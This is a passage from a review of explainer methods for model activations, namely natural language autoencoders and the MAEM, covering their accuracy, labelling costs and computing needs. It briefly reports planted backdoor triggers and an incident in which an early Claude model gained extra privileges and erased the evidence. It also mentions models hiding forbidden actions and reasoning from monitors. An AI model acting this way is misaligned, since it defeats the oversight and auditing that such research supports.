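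De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3.6-27B. Some tests used steering vectors, directions that push a model's output towards a concept, and a judge model had to pick the concept from ten options. Two other tests used activations from prompts that hint at a key word without stating it, and another used prompts that tell the model to focus on or mention a named topic. The score for these three tests is the share of prompts for which the word or topic appeared in at least one of eight generated texts.

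| Test | MAEM | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for 334 text concepts | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Steering vectors for 119 behaviours | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Unstated theme of a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Unstated step in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% |
| Topic that the model was told to focus on or mention | 40.5% | 38.1% |

The methods performed about equally well on steering vectors. The autoencoder did clearly better on unstated themes and steps, but its texts were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to include the right word. When a judge model assessed the texts, with a correction for false positives, the gap on themes was no longer significant (38.2% against 31.4%), but the autoencoder still did better on factual questions.

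The MAEM reproduced activations better. Its texts reached an average cosine of 0.80 with the target on the first attempt, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the autoencoder's. The comparison favours the MAEM because its training rewards reproducing activations. The autoencoder writes descriptions, and a description of a passage about war doesn't have to put the model in the same state as the passage does.

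The researchers also planted triggers, such as the word "Norway", that made a model produce a set phrase, such as "rage, hate, destroy". Given the direction that produced the phrase, the MAEM wrote at least one word of the phrase in 85% of attempts. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the MAEM never wrote the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that, in their own method, a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words.

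In eight attempts, the MAEM failed to activate about 11% of a set of 512 features, most often rare ones and ones that depend on position, such as features for lists and tables. Its examples are also too similar to one another. When another model described features from these examples, its descriptions covered only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a large collection of text. A person reading the examples could likewise think a feature is narrower than it is. De Schamphelaere and colleagues add that the explainer might still find meaningless text that scores well.

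### Relying on checks from outside

The objection that an explainer adds a second black box applies fully to a single description from a natural language autoencoder. The explainer is about as large as the model it explains and just as hard to interpret, and training it requires a reconstructor that nobody can interpret either. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues call their own method a black box. They can't tell which part of an activation led to a statement, and they concede that the explainer's output may include inferences that were never in the activation.

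The reconstruction score doesn't establish whether a description is accurate, because false details can improve the score and a consistent mislabelling wouldn't lower it. The trustworthy results in the paper all relied on a check against something outside the two networks, such as the original text, an attribution graph or a search of the training data. Without such a check, a description is weak evidence of why a model acted. MAEM examples have a built-in check, but it covers only whether the text activates the direction, so the interpretation still needs testing.

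Anthropic similarly advises its own researchers to look for themes and corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Claims about motives are the hardest to corroborate. Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that auditors commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented this removal, which is on record, as an attempt to avoid detection. That motive is an interpretation, however natural it seems.

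Anthropic expects to depend more on this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One priority is to monitor models by inspecting their activations, because their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another priority is to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is also the hardest kind of claim to check.

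## What the second model costs in labels, accuracy and computing

Natural language autoencoders need no reasons written by people, but they require training two large networks. Most earlier systems had small explainers but needed tens or hundreds of thousands of sentences written by people. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the explainer receives | Source of the explanation labels | Number of labels | Explained model frozen? | Link or test between text and model |
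|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues (birds) | Classifier's activations and species | Workers describing the bird | Five for each of 11,788 images | Yes | Wrong labels supplied for three photographs |
| Park and colleagues (photographs) | Image and question features, answer | Workers given the correct answer | 41,817 (VQA-X) and 54,090 (ACT-X) | VQA-X: frozen or fine-tuned; ACT-X: no | People guess whether a hidden answer was right |
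| Kim and colleagues (driving) | Video features, controller's outputs and, if aligned, its attention | Workers imagining they were driving instructors | Over 26,000 | Yes | Aligned attention maps |
| Camburu and colleagues (sentence pairs) | Features of both sentences and, if label-first, the label | Workers given the correct label | At least one for each of about 570,000 pairs | No | Label chosen from the text, in the explanation-first versions |
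| Hase and colleagues; Wiegreffe and colleagues (T5) | Sentence pair or question, sometimes with a label | Workers, mostly from *e-SNLI* | Reused | No | Observer's predictions; noise and hidden words |
| Menon and colleagues (tables) | About ten rows with the classifier's labels | A program that invents rules | About 200,000 | Yes | Stated rule compared with the classifier on new rows |
| Li and colleagues (language models) | A feature, an activation or a question with a hint | Measurements of the explained model | 12,642 per model for hints | Yes | Predictions compared with new measurements |
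| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (language models) | One activation | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, to start with | None in the main training | Yes | Edited descriptions, attribution graphs, a planted motive |

The bird count comes from Hendricks and colleagues. Reed and colleagues, who collected the sentences, report ten per image. The numbers are also a poor guide to the work involved, because a program can produce 200,000 rules with almost no human effort, while a person has to write each reason about a photograph.

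Ras and colleagues identify three drawbacks of training a network to write explanations alongside its main task. Suitable labels are hard and slow to obtain, several models are harder to train together than one, and the explanations can contradict one another, which undermines trust in them. They also expect joint training to need more computing power, time and specialised knowledge. However, developers can keep using a state-of-the-art network and adapt the text to its readers.

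### Paying people to write reasons

Camburu and colleagues employed 6,325 online workers to write explanations. Each worker must have written nearer 100 on average than the 860 the paper reports, which would come to 5.4 million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset could contain. If each explanation took one minute, 570,000 of them would take 9,500 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. Highlighting words and rewriting about 60,000 formulaic explanations took more time.

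Driving explanations take longer to collect because someone has to watch the video. Kim and colleagues' dataset covers more than 77 hours of driving, with a new action about every 11 seconds. Workers paused and rewound the videos to mark when each action began and ended.

Testing needs more labels per example than training does, because an answer can have several good explanations. Park and colleagues collected three explanations for each VQA-X question they set aside for tuning and testing, but usually only one for each training question. The tuning and testing questions make up 10% of the questions but account for a quarter of the explanations.

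Even explanations that people are paid to write are often mediocre. *e-ViL* had people rate human-written reasons from three datasets: VQA-X, VCR (questions about film scenes) and e-SNLI-VE (an adaptation of *e-SNLI* to photographs). Raters judged that 91.4% of the VQA-X reasons justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 87.9% for VCR and 82.8% for e-SNLI-VE. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human reasons averaged 79.3 and the best explainer model's averaged 68.5. An explainer that perfectly imitated the human reasons it was trained on would therefore still score about 79.

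Part of the problem is that people disagree about the correct label. When three of the *e-ViL* researchers labelled 100 pairs of photographs and sentences, all three chose the same label for only 54. For the other 46, a reason that supports one researcher's label counts against another's.

People also have to judge what the explainer writes. *e-ViL* used more than 200 annotators to rate about 3,600 generated explanations, with three ratings for each. It describes human ratings as far too expensive for choosing training settings, so it used automatic scores instead, which correlated only weakly with human ratings on the three datasets combined.

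In some fields, nobody can supply all the right labels. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, point out that a model trained to predict and explain at once needs correct explanations as well as labelled samples. They value deep learning for brain scans partly because it may find patterns that nobody has discovered. Experts can't describe unknown patterns in training explanations, so an explainer trained on their reasons would tend to leave out the patterns researchers hoped to find.

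### Reusing labels and needing fewer

Reusing explanations written for another task can save money. The premises in *e-SNLI* are captions of photographs, and an existing dataset, SNLI-VE, had already replaced each caption with its photograph. *e-ViL* added the *e-SNLI* explanations to SNLI-VE, which produced more than 430,000 examples with little new writing.

But a photograph shows more than its caption. The caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are inside a church, so the hypothesis that they are was originally labeled "neutral". Another caption of the same photograph mentions an open-air wedding, so the photograph contradicts the hypothesis. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 39% of the neutral labels were wrong for the photograph. They also found that 36% of the explanations were of low quality before any filtering.

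A language model compared each hypothesis with all five captions of its photograph, and neutral examples were removed if the captions seemed to show whether the hypothesis was true. This lowered the error rate among neutral labels to 24% in the sample, but only to 30% on a larger set that people had relabelled. Other filters removed poor explanations. In the finished dataset, raters thought that 17.2% of the explanations failed to justify the answer, twice the rate for VQA-X.

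Collecting explanations automatically can also make an explainer look better than it is. *e-ViL* describes VQA-E, a dataset built this way, in which people judged that only 66.5% of the explanations supported the answer. A trained explainer came within three points of that figure, mostly because the labels were so poor. *e-ViL* leaves the dataset out of its benchmark.

A network that already writes well needs fewer examples. *WeNLEX* uses five sentences per diagnosis for chest X-rays, so ten diagnoses would take only 50 sentences. But the network learns only a writing style from them, so whether so few are enough depends on how well the extra penalties in its training tie the text to the classifier.

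Li and colleagues similarly needed few of the available labels when they trained a copy of a language model to describe the model's features. With 0.8% of the training data, the copy did about as well as a method that had all the data and reused the description of the most similar feature. That is still about 32,000 descriptions, far too many to commission from experts. Li and colleagues used machine-written ones.

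### When a model writes the labels

Language models now write many of the labels that people used to write. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons for one of the 2025 driving models, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries used to start training a natural language autoencoder.

Having a language model write the labels is cheap, but its mistakes are likely to be more uniform than those of human workers. One worker among thousands who misreads a sentence affects a small part of the data, but if a single model writes every label and always misreads a certain kind of sentence, the explainer learns the misreading as if it were correct. People share bad habits too, as the formulaic explanations in *e-SNLI* show, but researchers can tell them to stop and ask them what they meant. Asking a language model why it wrote a label produces another explanation that needs checking.

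Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the biases in Opus's summaries by using mostly ordinary text, because conversations with an assistant might have led Opus to guess at the assistant's thoughts. They hoped the remaining biases would be more benign, but did not study them carefully.

People can check a sample of a model's work at little cost. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for whether they showed that the model knew it was being tested, and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%. Li and colleagues had someone compare pairs of feature descriptions that their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored. The person and the judge had the same preference for 64 of 100 pairs and opposite preferences for only three. (Their reported agreement of 81.25% includes partial credit for near misses.)

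Such checks work when a person can recognize the right answer. They would catch a summary by Opus that misreports the text, but not one that misreports what the explained model was computing, because neither Opus nor the person has seen that computation.

Whether a label records a measurement matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. A program wrote the labels for hints, but anyone can check them by rerunning the model being explained. The machine-written feature descriptions are less reliable, and poor ones caused many of the explainer's apparent failures.

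### The effect on the main task

If the explained model is frozen, adding an explainer can't make it less accurate. Joint training could reduce accuracy by dividing the network's capacity between two tasks, or increase accuracy because a reason contains more information than a label. *e-ViL* tested this by training three systems with and without explanations: PJ-X, which is a version of the Pointing and Justification model, and two later designs, FME and e-UG.

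| System | Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with joint training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | e-SNLI-VE | 69.7% | 69.2% | −0.5 |
| PJ-X | VCR | 38.5% | 39.0% | +0.5 |
| FME | e-SNLI-VE | 71.4% | 73.7% | +2.3 |
| FME | VCR | 35.7% | 48.9% | +13.2 |
| e-UG | VQA-X | 80.0% | 80.5% | +0.5 |
| e-UG | e-SNLI-VE | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| e-UG | VCR | 69.3% | 69.8% | +0.5 |

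Accuracy was equal or better in all but one combination. The researchers suggest that explanations may act as "learning instructions" for the main task, but say more experiments are needed to confirm this.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker than six gains in seven results would suggest, because five of the seven changes are no larger than half a point. When Camburu and colleagues trained the same classifier from five random starting points, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If these systems vary as much, two training runs could easily differ by half a point by chance. Both clear gains come from FME. On VCR, PJ-X started out about as inaccurate as FME but gained almost nothing, so these results don't show that explanations generally help weak systems.

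The table is better evidence that joint training does little harm. Training with explanations also made almost no difference to accuracy on *e-SNLI* or to planning scores in the 2025 driving experiments.

Accuracy suffers more when the decision has to depend on the explanation. The explanation-first versions of *e-SNLI* lost about two points, and the T5 pipeline was more than eleven points behind the joint model on the first release of the commonsense questions. Changing a model to make it easier to explain can also reduce accuracy. When Kim and colleagues made the driving controller's attention sparser, its acceleration errors grew. These designs are meant to tie the text more closely to the decision, so developers who want that may have to accept lower accuracy.

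Joint training can change a classifier's predictions without changing its accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 84% of the time can disagree on up to 32% of inputs if they get different ones wrong. This may not matter to a developer building a new system, but a hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already uses can't substitute another with the same accuracy.

### Training and running the explainer

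The early explainers were small. The label-first version of *e-SNLI* generates explanations with a single LSTM layer of 512 units, while the network that reads the sentences has 2,048 units in each direction. Because this version predicts the label first, it can also wait to generate an explanation until someone asks for one. An explanation-first system has to generate an explanation before every label, whether or not anyone reads it, and *NILE* generates three.

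Natural language autoencoders need far more computing. The explainer is as large as the model it explains, and the reconstructor is a copy of that model cut off at the layer under study. For the Claude models, that layer was usually two thirds of the way through, so the two networks together are roughly 1.7 times the size of the original. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, to raise the explained variance from 38% to 71%. That total excludes the earlier training on summaries.

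Each further improvement takes more training than the last, because the explained variance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three points, the next three points take another 2,000 steps and the three after that take 4,000. The extra training may not all be worthwhile, since Bazzani and Mossing found that some of the information useful to auditors peaked after the first 100 of 500 steps.

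A trained explainer also takes a lot of computing to use. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and rule out describing every token during a large model's training. Sparse autoencoders, or simple detectors trained to find one concept, might need little enough computing to run on every token during training.

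To limit computing, researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript. This is apparently why the descriptions missed some of the suspicion that Opus 4.6 openly expressed on the blackmail test, since the relevant words were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Describing more tokens might not have solved the problem, because the descriptions of tokens right next to those words did not mention a test either.

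Training that takes less computing can be enough for someone with a specific question. The researchers turned some of their explainers into activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and compared these with oracles that had first learned a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. The simpler task needed less computing, and the oracles trained on it first often worked about as well. After two or three million examples, though, some of them produced a reconstruction of the text instead of answering the question.

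The classifier will also change, and the explainer may then need retraining. If the two were trained jointly, both have to be trained again. With a frozen classifier, the developer can keep the human reasons and retrain only the explainer. These reasons describe the photograph or the sentence, so they remain usable but teach the explainer little about either version of the classifier. Labels based on measurements describe the classifier, so someone has to repeat the measurements for the new version. For hints this takes fairly little computing, since each label needs two runs of the model. MaNtLE needs no retraining because it takes each new classifier's predictions as input.

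Small changes to a model may not require a new explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explainers transfer well between versions of a model that differ only in their later training, although they did not study this carefully. Li and colleagues found that explainers built from close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as one built from the model itself. But all of them had trained on labels for Llama-3.1-8B, so this result doesn't show whether an explainer trained on an old version of a model still describes the new one correctly. The explainer will probably go on writing fluent text either way, so a developer who updates a model has to test it again on cases with known answers.
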